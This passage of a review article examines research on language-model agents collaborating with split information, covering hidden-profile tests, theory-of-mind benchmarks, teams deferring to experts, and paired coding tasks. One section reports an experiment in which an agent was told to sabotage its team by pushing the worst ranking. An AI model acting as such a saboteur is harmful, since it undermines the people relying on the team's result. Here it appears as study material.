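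The size of the overall improvement is also uncertain. The main results give an average rise of 0.079 in the pairs' score, while a comparison of dialogue lengths gives less than half that, from 0.402 to 0.439. The starting score of 0.402 is far below the average pair's score in the full study (about 0.62), which suggests that this comparison covered mostly weaker models. The solo agent also did not receive the changes that were made for the pairs. It already gets to review its answer once, which raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's solo score by 0.046, entirely on spatial tasks. If more thorough checking would raise solo scores further, part of the 38% comes from better checking in general rather than from collaboration.

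### Hidden profiles

On a split map, each agent can see from the question marks that something is missing. In a hidden profile, where the shared facts favour a wrong option, agents have no such sign, and they don't know which of their own facts are private. If they compare first impressions, they will find that they all agree, and may see no reason to keep talking.

Stasser and Titus introduced this design in 1985 to study how groups make decisions. According to a summary of later research by Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) in *Consilience*, groups tend to mention and repeat what several members already know, so discussion often strengthens their first preference. Lu, Yuan and McLeod's (2012) meta-analysis of such experiments found that groups discussed substantially more shared than private information, and were significantly less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members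 all had every fact.

Some of this bias would arise even if nobody were careless or stubborn, because a fact that more people know has more chances to be mentioned. Suppose each of four people independently has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know. A fact that all four know will come up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), and a fact that only one knows will come up 30% of the time.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) turned the design into HiddenBench, a test for language models. In one task, four agents must choose where to send people in an emergency. They all know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies, that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers, and that North Hill has only a school without privacy and a mudslide on its walking trails. North Hill therefore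 looks like the worst choice. But one agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a massive fire is blocking the truck. No single private fact is enough to rule out West City or East Town, but together they rule out both, and the driveway to North Hill is still open.

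HiddenBench has 65 tasks. Li and colleagues wrote three, adapted five from experiments with people, and kept 57 of 200 more that GPT-4.1 generated. To pass, a task had to be one that GPT-4.1 agents, before any discussion, solved at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only their own. This filter checks the first two requirements for a split task only for GPT-4.1, and other models may find the tasks easier or harder.

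Across 15 models, agents gave the right answer 30.1% of the time after discussing their separate facts, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1% in groups and 98.1% alone. GPT-5 nano gained nothing from discussion. How well a model did alone was a poor predictor of how well it did in a group, as the GPT-5 models tested did hardly better in groups than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini.

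People find these tasks hard too. On the three tasks that Li and colleagues wrote, the accuracy of human groups rose from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% after it, while people who had all the facts reached 60.4%. GPT-4.1 agents rose from 0.8% to 23.3%, and reached 73.3% with all the facts. GPT-4.1 was thus better than people at drawing the right conclusion from the full set of facts, but worse at gathering those facts through discussion.

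### Failing to share or failing to combine

A group can fail a hidden profile task because its members never mention their private facts, or because nobody combines those facts once they are shared. To test this, Li and colleagues tried three separate changes to the discussion on 18 of the tasks. In one, software added everything an agent knew to its first message. In another, an extra agent acted as secretary and summarised the discussion after each round. In the third, each agent spent two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving a reason the leading option might be wrong, then summed up the evidence before voting.

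| Discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| With a secretary | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Share and challenge, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| All facts revealed at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Both models nearly always found the answer once all the facts had been shared, so the problem was in sharing them. On the three hand-written tasks, telling the agents to share all information raised GPT-4.1's score only to 46.7%, and telling them that they might hold different facts raised it to 36.7%.

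The improvement from the structured discussion is probably smaller than it appears in the table, because scores for the ordinary discussions were unusually low in this experiment. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 17.3% on these 18 tasks but 55.0% on the full set of 65, and the smaller Flash-Lite scored 4.3% and 39.4%. Li and colleagues picked 15 of the 18 tasks at random, and chance alone is unlikely to produce differences that large. They may have run or scored the ordinary discussions differently in this experiment.

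They also tried telling some of the agents to disagree. With one dissenter among four agents, GPT-4.1's score on the hand-written tasks rose from 23.3% to 49.2%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 88.9% to 30.6%. Dissent can stop a group from settling on an answer too early, but it seems to have hindered a group that was already sharing its facts.

Li and colleagues report that larger groups gained less from discussion, which added about 35 percentage points in groups of three and less than one point in groups of seven. But groups of six gained more than groups of five, and the larger groups worked on different tasks, with only five tasks for each size. Private facts may be easier to miss when they are spread across more people, but this experiment is too small to show it.

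### When a team beats one agent with all the facts

In *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that some teams whose members each held part of the facts did better than a single agent that had all of them. They tested seven models on 180 problems in which agents either plan a menu from what they know about ingredients and guests, or divide jobs among three agents with limited resources. In the job problems, each agent knows its own resources and part of the common stock, and one agent leads and makes the final decision. A program calculates the best possible plan, and the team's score is the percentage of that plan's value that it achieves. A plan that breaks the rules scores zero.

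On most of the menus, the single agent with all the facts outscored the team, sometimes by a wide margin. On menus with only numerical information, GPT-4.1 mini scored 99.3 alone and 35.5 as a team when both had a calculator and a program that solves for the best plan. Results on the job problems were mixed. The table also includes a setting in which team members discuss the problem although each already has all the facts. All the agents had the same tools.

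| Model | One agent, all facts, one decision | Team, separate facts | Team, all facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 93.4 | 76.1 | 99.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89.3 | 80.6 | 93.9 |
| GLM-4.7 | 63.4 | 64.4 | 81.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 44.8 | 68.0 | 96.3 |

GPT-4.1 mini clearly did better as a team with separate facts than alone, by 23 points. So did the small model Qwen3-30B, which scored 60.0 as a team and 36.2 alone. GLM-4.7's one-point lead as a team is too small to distinguish from chance, given standard errors of four to six points.

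Wang and colleagues concluded from examples that discussion had given the agents a chance to notice and correct their errors. The solo agent made one decision and stopped, so it was a weaker baseline than the solo agents in the maze study, which could review their answers. The last column supports this explanation. GPT-4.1 mini's team scored 96.3 when every member had all the facts, so separating the facts did lower its score, by 28 points. The benefit came from having several rounds, and a solo agent with the same number of attempts and the same tools might have done as well. Without that comparison, these results don't show that a team can beat a well-informed agent by talking.

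A team can pool its facts and still fail. In the job problems, the solver's last plan for GPT-5.1 was worth 96.7 on average, which would have been impossible if the agents had given it badly wrong information. But the agents never submitted that plan unchanged. They worked out their own, which scored 76.1. An evaluator who saw only the final score might have blamed the conversation for the failure.

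### Whether more turns help

HiddenBench and the experiments by Sun and colleagues offer some evidence on whether longer conversations help agents that share too little, but little of it suggests that they do. Sun and colleagues also cite *MT-PingEval* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026), a set of games with private information, for its work on the effects of the number of turns.

On the three hand-written HiddenBench tasks, GPT-4.1 agents were right 10.8% of the time after 5 rounds, 20.0% after 10, 23.3% after 15 and 13.3% after 20. Li and colleagues suggest that long discussions reinforce a wrong consensus, but the standard errors are 3 to 10 points, so the drop after 15 rounds could be chance. At every length, accuracy was far below the 73.3% the agents reached when they had all the facts.

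In the 32-task study, only 4% of the completed dialogues between copies of a model ran to the limit of 50 exchanges. Those scored 0.242 on average, compared with 0.644 for dialogues that the agents ended themselves. Hard problems produce both long conversations and low scores, so this doesn't prove that talking longer did harm, but the agents were clearly not close to an answer. The four added instructions cut the average dialogue from 18.2 turns to 15.9 while scores rose, but each message became longer and the total amount of text grew by 43%. A test of conversation length should therefore keep the total number of tokens constant and vary only the number of turns, to separate the benefit of replying to each other from the benefit of writing more.

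### Are the puzzles too artificial?

Failures in half-hidden mazes may not predict anything about useful work, since nobody deploys agents to walk through such mazes. The researchers have addressed this concern in different ways.

*The Collaboration Gap* treats the mazes as a lower bound. It argues that if agents struggle with something this simple, they will struggle more when two coding agents each see only some of the files and must agree on folders, package versions and conventions. This is a conjecture, and in some cases there are reasons to expect the opposite. Programmers have long had shared conventions for naming files and functions, and an agent that is unsure what a function returns can often run it, while the maze was designed without these aids.

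Sun and colleagues reply that they did not invent the problems, which include scheduling across time zones, packing items into containers and planning routes for several robots in a warehouse. Only the individual examples and the split are artificial, and the experiment is meant to test the split. They also give each of the four stages a counterpart in software work: naming the file or test run behind a claim, asking what a partner's function returns, writing down how the changes fit together, and rechecking the reasoning before approving it. But they accept that their puzzles do not directly correspond to the work agents do in practice, where a different stage may be the weakest.

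HiddenBench comes closest to ordinary decisions. Li and colleagues defend its simplicity by arguing that real decisions rarely have a checkable answer. Decades of experiments with people also support the design.

Even with these replies, the size of the gap can't be assumed to carry over to other tasks or models. Within one study, it ranged from 15% for constraint tasks to 44% for spatial ones, and from about half of the solo score for the weakest models to 6% for GPT-5. To find out how much a particular team will lose, a developer has to take a sample of that team's own tasks, divide the information among the agents, and measure the gap.

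The puzzles also leave out the difficulty real teams have in choosing what to share. Each agent's private information fits into one message, so the best strategy is usually to send all of it, and the puzzles largely test whether the agents think of doing so. An agent with ten thousand files or a client's confidential records cannot send everything, so it has to work out which few facts its partner needs.

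## Testing whether agents use theory of mind

Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, give an example in which each agent ends up knowing something different. Agents A, B and C need to meet for an hour at 14:00, 15:00 or 16:00, and at first all of them are free at all three times. B then finds that it can't make 14:00 and tells only A. C finds that it can't make 15:00 and also tells only A. A now knows that only 16:00 works, but B still thinks 15:00 is possible and C still thinks 14:00 is.

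A tester could ask a model whether B in this story knows that 15:00 is out (it doesn't) and which slot B will propose if it wants the earliest one (15:00). The tester could also have the model play A and send B one message before B books a room. "C can't do 15:00" would solve the problem. "You can't do 14:00, so book the earliest slot that's left" is true but useless, because B already knows about 14:00 and will book 15:00. A model can answer both questions correctly and still send the useless message, because nothing forces it to use the same inference when it writes as A.

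*Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what another agent will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to that agent. Most tests measure the literal kind, although teamwork depends on the functional kind.

### Questions about stories

Hi-ToM, one of the older tests, contains nested questions, such as where Anna thinks Ben thinks the keys are. For ExploreToM, a program tracks what each character has seen and searches for stories that models get wrong. The April 2025 version of Coral included both tests. SimpleToM separately tests whether models can infer what a character knows and predict what the character will do as a result. According to the summary in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), models were good at the inference and much worse at the prediction.

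High scores on such tests can come from shortcuts. *ToMBench* (2024) uses the term "Clever Hans" for models that pick up on accidental patterns in the stories without tracking anyone's beliefs. The survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) adds that models may have seen the classic stories during training. Low scores can also mislead. The same survey cites Pi and colleagues, who traced many errors to a poor grasp of the physical situation rather than a failure to represent beliefs.

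The early scores are also out of date. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, both from 2024, did only slightly better than chance on ExploreToM. Yin and colleagues tested newer models, and measured beliefs and actions in the same tasks. In their household task, the model reads what happened in a house and states where each character thinks each object is. It can then direct the characters towards a shared goal. In the calendar task, five agents share their calendars, two of them learn that an appointment can't be moved, and not everyone hears about it. The model states what each agent believes about all the calendars and plans five meetings as each agent would, keeping the penalty for moving appointments as low as possible. The table shows percentages.

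| | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household: beliefs right | 71.2 | 99.4 | 94.7 |
| Household: outdated beliefs right | 64.0 | 94.3 | 88.3 |
| Household: goal reached | 95.0 | 92.5 | 95.0 |
| Calendars: all of an agent's beliefs right | 100.0 | 97.0 | 92.8 |
| Calendars: best plan for that agent | 68.9 | 100.0 | 81.0 |

Gemini scores almost perfectly on both kinds of belief, so stories of this kind are no longer difficult for the best models. Nearly three quarters of Claude's errors in the household task involved objects whose location the character did not know.

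On calendars, Claude seems to know what everyone believes but to be unable to act on it. Part of its difficulty was with the scheduling itself, since it found the best plan in at most 84% of cases even when Yin and colleagues gave it the correct beliefs. The plans are also a weak test of perspective. In 466 of 485 cases, the plan that was best given all the facts was also best from the agent's perspective, so a model could have passed without tracking who knew what. Of Claude's 151 failures, 142 were among these 466 cases. In the other 19, where the agent's perspective changed the best plan, Claude and GPT each got 10 right and Gemini got all 19.

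### Predicting a partner without adapting to it

Riemer and colleagues looked for a test so simple that failure would be hard to excuse. They had models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that always made the same move. A win earned 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. They measured adaptation by regret, the reward an agent misses by not playing the best reply to its partner:

regret per round = (total reward of the best strategy − total reward received) / number of rounds

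Against a partner that always plays rock, the best strategy earns 1 point per round. An agent that picks its moves at random earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1 point per round.

Llama-2-70B predicted its partner's next move correctly 96.8% of the time, but its regret was 0.971, almost the same as for random play. If it had played the winning reply to each of its predictions, its regret would have been 0.048. Mixtral, the best model in this first experiment, predicted 96.7% of moves correctly and had a regret of 0.542, while a simple program that learned from past moves and rewards had a regret of 0.083. The gap between prediction and play also appeared in the Battle of the Sexes, a cooperative game in which two players both gain from choosing the same option but each has a different favourite. Mixtral predicted 97.3% of its partner's moves in that game, yet its regret was almost ten times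 what it would have been if it had acted on its predictions.

It is less clear that the missing skill is theory of mind. Riemer and colleagues also told Llama-3-70B what its partner was about to play, and its regret in rock, paper, scissors was still 0.238, or 0.153 when the prompt stressed maximising the reward. A better model of the partner wouldn't help an agent that chooses badly even when it knows the partner's next move. The simple program adapted well using only a record of moves and rewards, so low regret doesn't require reasoning about a partner's mind. Riemer and colleagues accept this, and define functional theory of mind by what an agent achieves, whatever goes on inside it. Regret is therefore a good measure of how well an agent adapts, but it can't establish why the agent adapts well or badly.

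They also answer several objections. One is that playing the three moves equally often is the textbook strategy, because no opponent can exploit it. They reply that this protects against the worst possible opponent, while a user wants an agent that adapts to the partner it has. Another is that prediction is enough when a model only advises people. They partly agree, but note that a person who wants a forecast will often want a recommendation too. A third is that training would easily fix the problem. They answer that the experiment would still show that good prediction doesn't guarantee good adaptation.

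Their own results with a reasoning model qualify the argument. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had a regret of 0.074 against the fixed partner, slightly better than the simple program, although it predicted only 63.7% of the partner's moves. When the partner reacted to the model's previous moves, the model's regret rose to 0.906, against 0.224 for the program. In the Battle of the Sexes, the model did better than the program with both kinds of partner. Later researchers have mostly built on the distinction. *DialToM* (2026), for example, has separate tests for interpreting a conversation so far and for forecasting where it will go.

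### Tests in which agents have to act

Interactive tests make success depend on what partners know. In an early one, *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models* (2023), agents searched for bombs and defused them together, and the researchers looked at the agents' beliefs as well as the team's results. In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) set a similar test in a simulated house. Each agent can enter only some rooms, has private facts, and can send only a few messages. The researchers kept a task only if agents could complete it when everyone knew all the private facts, which rules out tasks that are too hard to carry out. At the end of each run, they asked the agents what other agents knew. The table shows the results on cooperative tasks, in percent.

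| Model | Standard tasks completed | Standard questions right | Hard tasks completed | Hard questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 53.0 | 34.8 | 7.6 | 60.6 |
| Gemini Flash | 43.9 | 39.4 | 3.0 | 45.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 21.2 | 22.7 | 3.0 | 45.5 |
| o3 | 13.6 | 33.3 | 7.6 | 56.1 |

On the hard tasks, all four models could often say what their partners knew but rarely completed the task. Juneja and colleagues treat this gap as their main finding, but the way they built the hard set exaggerates it. An AI agent wrote the tasks after seeing examples, and 90% of the examples for the hard set were tasks that leading models had failed. For the standard set the figure was 80%, and the gap was smaller or reversed. Gemini Pro's completion rate on the standard tasks was higher than its accuracy on questions about what its partners knew.

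Juneja and colleagues read 40 of the failures and attributed 37 to poor coordination of knowledge. In one, an agent knew which cabinet the team had to use but sent the cabinet's number only after its partners had used up their messages and put the object on the wrong one. In eight cases, an agent did its physical job but never made sure that the teammate who needed to know had found out.

*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) uses a word game. Two teammates share four secret keywords, such as star, jazz, thunder and plane. One of them receives a code, say 2-3-4, and gives a hint for each digit, such as "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". The other must work out the code from the hints. An opponent also hears the hints but doesn't know the keywords, so the hints must be clear to the teammate but obscure to the opponent.

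After a model had given its hints, Lupu and colleagues asked it to predict the opponent's guess. The opponent guessed the code correctly on about 52% of turns, but every model except Llama-3.1-70B predicted a correct guess on nearly every turn. They did so even on the first turn, when the opponent could only guess at random, and even when the prompt stressed that the opponent did not know the keywords. The models seem to have judged the hints using their own knowledge of the keywords. Lupu and colleagues also replayed ten games between human teammates, with a model in place of the person who decoded the hints. The people had won four of the ten games, while the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, won 17% of its replays. Ten games is a small sample and these models are now old, but they misjudged the opponent's perspective too consistently for it to be chance.

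In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own. They must play cards in order, with a limited supply of hints about colour or number. A good hint tells a partner something useful that it doesn't know yet. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models in teams of two to five copies of the same model. The best reasoning models averaged about 15 to 18 points out of 25, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced human players. In trial runs where the prompt left out what the other players knew about their own cards, agents gave hints that their partners didn't need.

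Ramesh and colleagues then compared two ways of tracking the game. In one, software listed what each card could still be, given the hints so far. In the other, four of the best models had to keep their own notes on what every player knew. Scores were lower in the second setting, by about 1.2 points for o3, 2.1 for Grok 3 mini, and 3.7 for both o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But agents in that setting also had to track their own cards and how cards moved after each play, so ordinary memory errors probably account for some of the loss.

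### Whether theory-of-mind scores predict team results

If theory of mind helps teams, agents that are better at it should do better together. *LLM-Hanabi* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested this in five-player games. Whenever an agent gave a hint, it wrote down its reason and how it expected the receiver to understand the hint. The receiver wrote down what it took the hint to mean, and a judge model scored how well these statements matched. Across 14 models, the game score correlated with both receivers' understanding (0.76) and hint-givers' predictions (0.58).

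Liang and colleagues conclude that understanding a partner matters more than predicting how the partner will understand you. With only 14 models, though, the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance. They also did not control for general ability, which could raise both the game score and the theory-of-mind scores. Some models do not fit the pattern. For example, Llama-3.3-70B understood hints better than Qwen3-30B (81.7 against 72.6 out of 100) but scored lower in the game (7.2 against 19.6).

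Comparing versions of one model avoids part of this problem. Lupu and colleagues tested a Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had trained on ExploreToM's stories. When it decoded human hints, games lasted 2.5 turns on average, compared with 3.0 for the original Llama. It also intercepted fewer codes as the opponent, though that difference was within the margin of error. Training on stories therefore didn't improve performance in this game and may have worsened it.

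Training on actual play seems to carry over better. Ramesh and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on rated Hanabi moves, then tested it in a different game where ten agents must jointly hit a hidden number. Its teams won 73% and 71.5% of games in two trials, compared with 61% and 60.5% before training. The training also made the model better at following long texts, so better modelling of partners is only one possible reason for the improvement.

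The household task shows why a link between tracking beliefs and completing tasks can be hard to find. All three 2026 models reached the goal in 37 or 38 of 40 tasks, although Claude was wrong about beliefs far more often than Gemini. Yin and colleagues also ran simple scripts in place of a model. A script that started from what each character believed completed 42 of 43 tasks, one that started from where the objects really were completed 13, and one that explored first completed 39. Beliefs therefore mattered a great deal, but a team could make up for not tracking them by exploring. Tasks that let agents search easily will tend to hide differences in theory of mind.

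### Telling agents to think about their partners

A prompt can change how much agents think about each other without changing the model. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, varied the prompt this way in the game that Ramesh and colleagues later borrowed. Each of ten agents proposes a number, and the sum must match a hidden target. The agents can't communicate and learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the group keeps overshooting, so they need to settle into different roles.

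Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three prompts. One contained only the rules, one also gave each agent a persona, and one added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. With that instruction, the agents took on more distinct and stable roles, and their guesses were more informative about where the group was heading. The share of groups that found the number did not differ significantly between the prompts. An indirect analysis suggested that the instruction raised success by about three percentage points through better coordination, but the 95% interval just included zero. In tests with the reasoning model Qwen3, some agents got stuck in endless loops as they tried to reconcile their own search strategy with the group's feedback.

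Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, found a clearer but small effect. They tested 41 open models in six economic games, most of which reward players individually for holding back from the group. On a scale from 0 (the best outcome for the group) to 1 (purely selfish play), a prompt to reason about the other players moved behaviour 0.035 towards the group. A prompt to reason step by step had no detectable effect, so longer thinking alone doesn't explain the shift. Models that cooperated more in the games also wrote better scientific reports as teams, even after Kumar and colleagues controlled for general ability. But this finding concerns a model's willingness to cooperate, and a willing agent can still misjudge what its partner knows.

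### Changing only what the partner knows

A more direct test keeps the task the same and changes only what the partner knows. Yin and colleagues came close by writing two versions of each calendar story, one in which the whole group heard about the change and one in which only one colleague did. GPT-6.1 Sol did worse on five of 29 tasks when the news was private, and Gemini did worse on none. But private news also gives the agents different calendars, so a lower score could come from having more separate scheduling problems to solve.

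A variation on the meeting avoids this. A knows that C can't do 14:00 and that D can't do 15:00, so the right slot is always 16:00. B will book the earliest slot it believes to be free. In one version of the story, C copied B in on its message to A, and in the other, D did. A may forward one of the two messages to B and write nothing else, so it should forward the one B hasn't seen. A simple program can play B, so that the booking depends only on A's choice.

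Limiting A to one message prevents it from succeeding by forwarding everything without considering B. The evaluator should count a pair of stories as passed only if A chooses correctly in both. An agent that always forwards the same message then scores 0%, and one that chooses at random scores 25%.

Agents that fail should go through two more runs. In the first, the evaluator starts a new conversation and asks the model which conflict B doesn't know about. In the second, the model plays A again, but the prompt states what B knows. If A now forwards the right message, it had failed to work out what B knew. If it still forwards the wrong one, theory of mind is probably not the problem. It probably wasn't the problem for the Llama agent either, which knew its partner's next move and still chose badly.

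Success needs checking as well, because A might only be reacting to B's name. The evaluator can address the original message to B in both versions of the test and have it bounce in one, so that only the delivery differs. The evaluator can also vary how B learns of a conflict, for instance from a shared calendar or by being on a call, because an agent that passes only when B was copied in has learned a rule about email rather than how to track what B knows.

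Predictions of a partner's behaviour need a similar check. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), agents choose targets and try to predict which targets the others will pick. In the cooperative setting, their predictions were right more than 70% of the time on the first step, before they had seen any of the others' choices. Seeing those choices did not make their predictions more accurate. They could have made most of them from the layout of the task, without learning anything about the other agents.

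## Testing teams that divide expertise or work

Knowing what a teammate knows is useful only if the team acts on it. If one member understands the subject far better than the rest, the others should usually follow its advice. If each member builds part of a product, the parts have to work together.

### Whether a team follows its expert

A team that does worse than its best member may have failed to identify that member, or it may have known and not followed the advice. To separate these explanations, Pappu and colleagues ran each task with a team that wasn't told which member was the expert, with a team whose prompt named the expert, and with the expert alone.

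identification gap = team score, expert named − team score, expert not named

leveraging gap = expert's score alone − team score, expert named

They started with exercises that psychologists use to study human teams. In NASA Moon Survival, team members have crash-landed on the Moon and must rank 15 items by how much each would help them survive. Lost at Sea is a similar exercise set after a yacht fire. In Student Body President, the members rank four candidates, and the facts they all share lead to the wrong ranking, as in a hidden profile. A team's error is how far each item is from its correct place, added up over all items, so an item ranked third that belongs first adds two.

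One of the four agents received all the special information, such as NASA's reasons for its ranking. Each agent ranked the items alone. The agents then talked for four rounds, in random order, and voted on the final answer. The table shows average errors, where lower is better. The last column comes from a control in which all four agents had the special information.

| Task | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Expert alone | Team of four experts |
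|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA Moon Survival | 25.1 | 25.4 | 15.0 | 16.2 |
| Lost at Sea | 31.8 | 30.6 | 21.4 | 19.1 |
| Student Body President | 6.1 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

On the two survival tasks, naming the expert hardly helped, so nearly all of the shortfall was a leveraging gap. On Student Body President, naming the expert removed almost half of the shortfall, so identifying the expert mattered about as much as leveraging their expertise. A random ranking of the four candidates has an average error of 5, so teams that didn't know who the expert was did worse than chance, probably because the shared facts misled them. Teams of four experts did about as well as one expert, so talking was not harmful in itself.

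The instructions clearly told the agents to adopt the expert's complete ranking, change it only for a specific reason, and avoid compromise. When Pappu and colleagues used software to search for a better prompt, the search produced an instruction to copy the expert exactly. That instruction reduced the error on the Moon task from 23.2 to 16.8, but the expert alone still had a lower error, 13.6.

The voting rule may account for some of the gap. Ties were broken at random, and four agents can easily produce four slightly different lists of 15 items. If the agents voted on whole lists and all four differed, the expert's list would win only a quarter of the time. The team of four experts doesn't rule this out, because any of its lists would have been good. The ranking tasks also used only Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, so the results may not apply to current models.

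### Averaging protects against saboteurs and dilutes experts

In one conversation on the Moon task, the expert declined to rank a portable heating unit higher because the crew would be on the light side of the Moon in spacesuits that control their own temperature. Another agent acknowledged this but proposed eighth place as a compromise. Pappu and colleagues used a language model to count such compromises in 30 conversations per task. On the Moon and president tasks, teams whose non-experts proposed more compromises fell further behind the expert (correlations of 0.55 and 0.69), and teams whose non-experts deferred more did better. On Lost at Sea, the correlations were in the same direction but not statistically significant. Compromise may not always be the cause, since a team with more to disagree about will both compromise more and make more errors.

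A simple calculation shows what averaging would do. Suppose the expert puts an item in the right place, the other members all put it d places away, and the team takes the average. With n members, the remaining error is

d × (n − 1) / n

A team of two keeps half of the error, a team of four keeps three quarters, and a team of eight keeps seven eighths. If everyone in a team of n is right except a saboteur who is d places off, the error is d / n, which shrinks as the team grows.

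Both predictions match what Pappu and colleagues observed. In teams of two, four and eight agents, larger teams fell further behind the expert on all three ranking tasks, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.59. But each team had only one expert, whose share of the team fell from a half to an eighth. The result shows that an expert's influence weakens among many non-experts, but larger teams with more experts might do better.

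In the sabotage test, the researchers gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to make the team do badly. Performance hardly fell on either survival task. But each condition had only three runs, and the worst possible ranking is so implausible that agents might have rejected it instead of averaging it with the others. The result still fits the experiments by Hao and colleagues, in which an agent with three supporters rarely switched to a lone dissenter's wrong answer. Pappu and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable causes the averaging, but they did not test models without that training.

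### What the gaps on standard benchmarks measure

Pappu and colleagues then gave mixed teams of four models 100 problems from each of five benchmarks. These teams included stronger models. The team for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), for example, consisted of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | SimpleQA | HLE | MATH-500 |
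|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no discussion | 83 | 73 | 44 | 14 | 61 |
| Team, expert not named | 86 | 76 | 51 | 28 | 63 |
| Best single model | 86.5 | 78 | 52 | 29 | 73.5 |
| Team, expert named | 86 | 83 | 60 | 36 | 75 |
| At least one member right | 91.8 | 88.8 | 62.3 | 47.5 | 79 |

The relative synergy gaps of 6.3% to 41.1% come from comparing the second row with the last. On HLE, for example, the gap is (47.5 − 28) / 47.5, or 41.1%. The "best member" in this calculation is whichever model was right on each problem, so no single model could reach that score. Measured against the best single model, the gaps are 0.6% to 14.3%, and all except the one on MATH-500 are well within the margin of error for 100 problems.

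According to the paper's conclusion, teams fell short of the ceiling by 6.3% to 41.1% "even when told who the expert is", but these figures come from runs where the prompt didn't name the expert. When it did, the gaps were 3.7% to 24.2%, and the team beat its best single model on four of the five benchmarks. This isn't evidence of strong synergy in ordinary use, because the prompt named the model that had done best on that problem, which a real team could not know. An agent that copied the named expert's answer would have matched the ceiling.

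These scores also weaken the claim that following the expert is the main difficulty. On MATH-500, naming the expert added 12 points and left the team 4 points below the ceiling. It added 9 points on SimpleQA and left a gap of about 2, and it added 7 on GPQA Diamond and left about 6. This remaining gap, the leveraging gap, was larger than the gain from naming the expert only on MMLU-Pro and HLE. So agents sometimes ignore an expert they know about, but on several benchmarks they lost more points because they didn't know who the expert was.

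Discussion did better than an independent vote on all five benchmarks. The difference was largest on HLE, where GPT-5 alone scored 29% and the next best member 15%. The weaker models often outvoted GPT-5, but with discussion the team nearly matched its score. Without a reflection control, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from models reconsidering their answers, but discussion seems to work better than voting when one member is much stronger than the others.

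### Building one program in two workspaces

Agents that share a job have to combine their contributions into one product, so they can't settle their differences with a vote. Programmers usually make their changes in separate copies of a program and merge them later. Software can combine changes to different lines automatically, but if two people changed the same lines, it reports a merge conflict and someone has to decide what to keep.

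*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks of this kind, built from 12 open-source code libraries. Two agents start with the same code, and each receives a description of one feature to add. They can't see each other's feature or workspace, but they can send messages at any time. In one example, one agent changes how a program saves images while the other adds a backup function to the same process. The features are small, at about 52 changed lines each, and the researchers wrote a joint solution for every set of features to make sure they could coexist. But the separate reference solutions conflict in 77% of the tasks.

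When the agents finish, software merges their changes and runs hidden tests for both features. If an ordinary merge fails, the software tries keeping both agents' lines, then uses a small model trained to resolve trivial conflicts. The pair succeeds only if both features pass. For the solo score, one agent has the full information and builds both features. The scores in the table are calculated from the number of tasks completed.

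| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 28.1% | 20.2 | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 25.8% | 21.3 | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2% | 14.0% | 22.2 | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 21.6% | 13.3% | 8.3 | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6.3% | 4.6% | 1.7 | 27% |

Khatua and colleagues write that the GPT-5 and Claude pairs succeed about 25% of the time, "around 50% lower" than one agent. That is a relative drop, rounded up slightly, and is equal to a collaboration gap of about 20 percentage points. The abstract's average drop of 30% must also be relative, since no model lost more than about 22 points, but it is too low to match the task counts. Across all five models, completed tasks fell from 1,039 to 558, or 46%.

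In a smaller experiment, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of this decline was inevitable if each added agent also meant another feature. A pair that succeeds 68.6% of the time has about an 83% chance of passing each feature, and at that rate four features would all pass only 47% of the time. Harder coordination could explain the further drop to 30.0%, but the experiment covered only 46 tasks.

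### Why messages prevent conflicts without raising success

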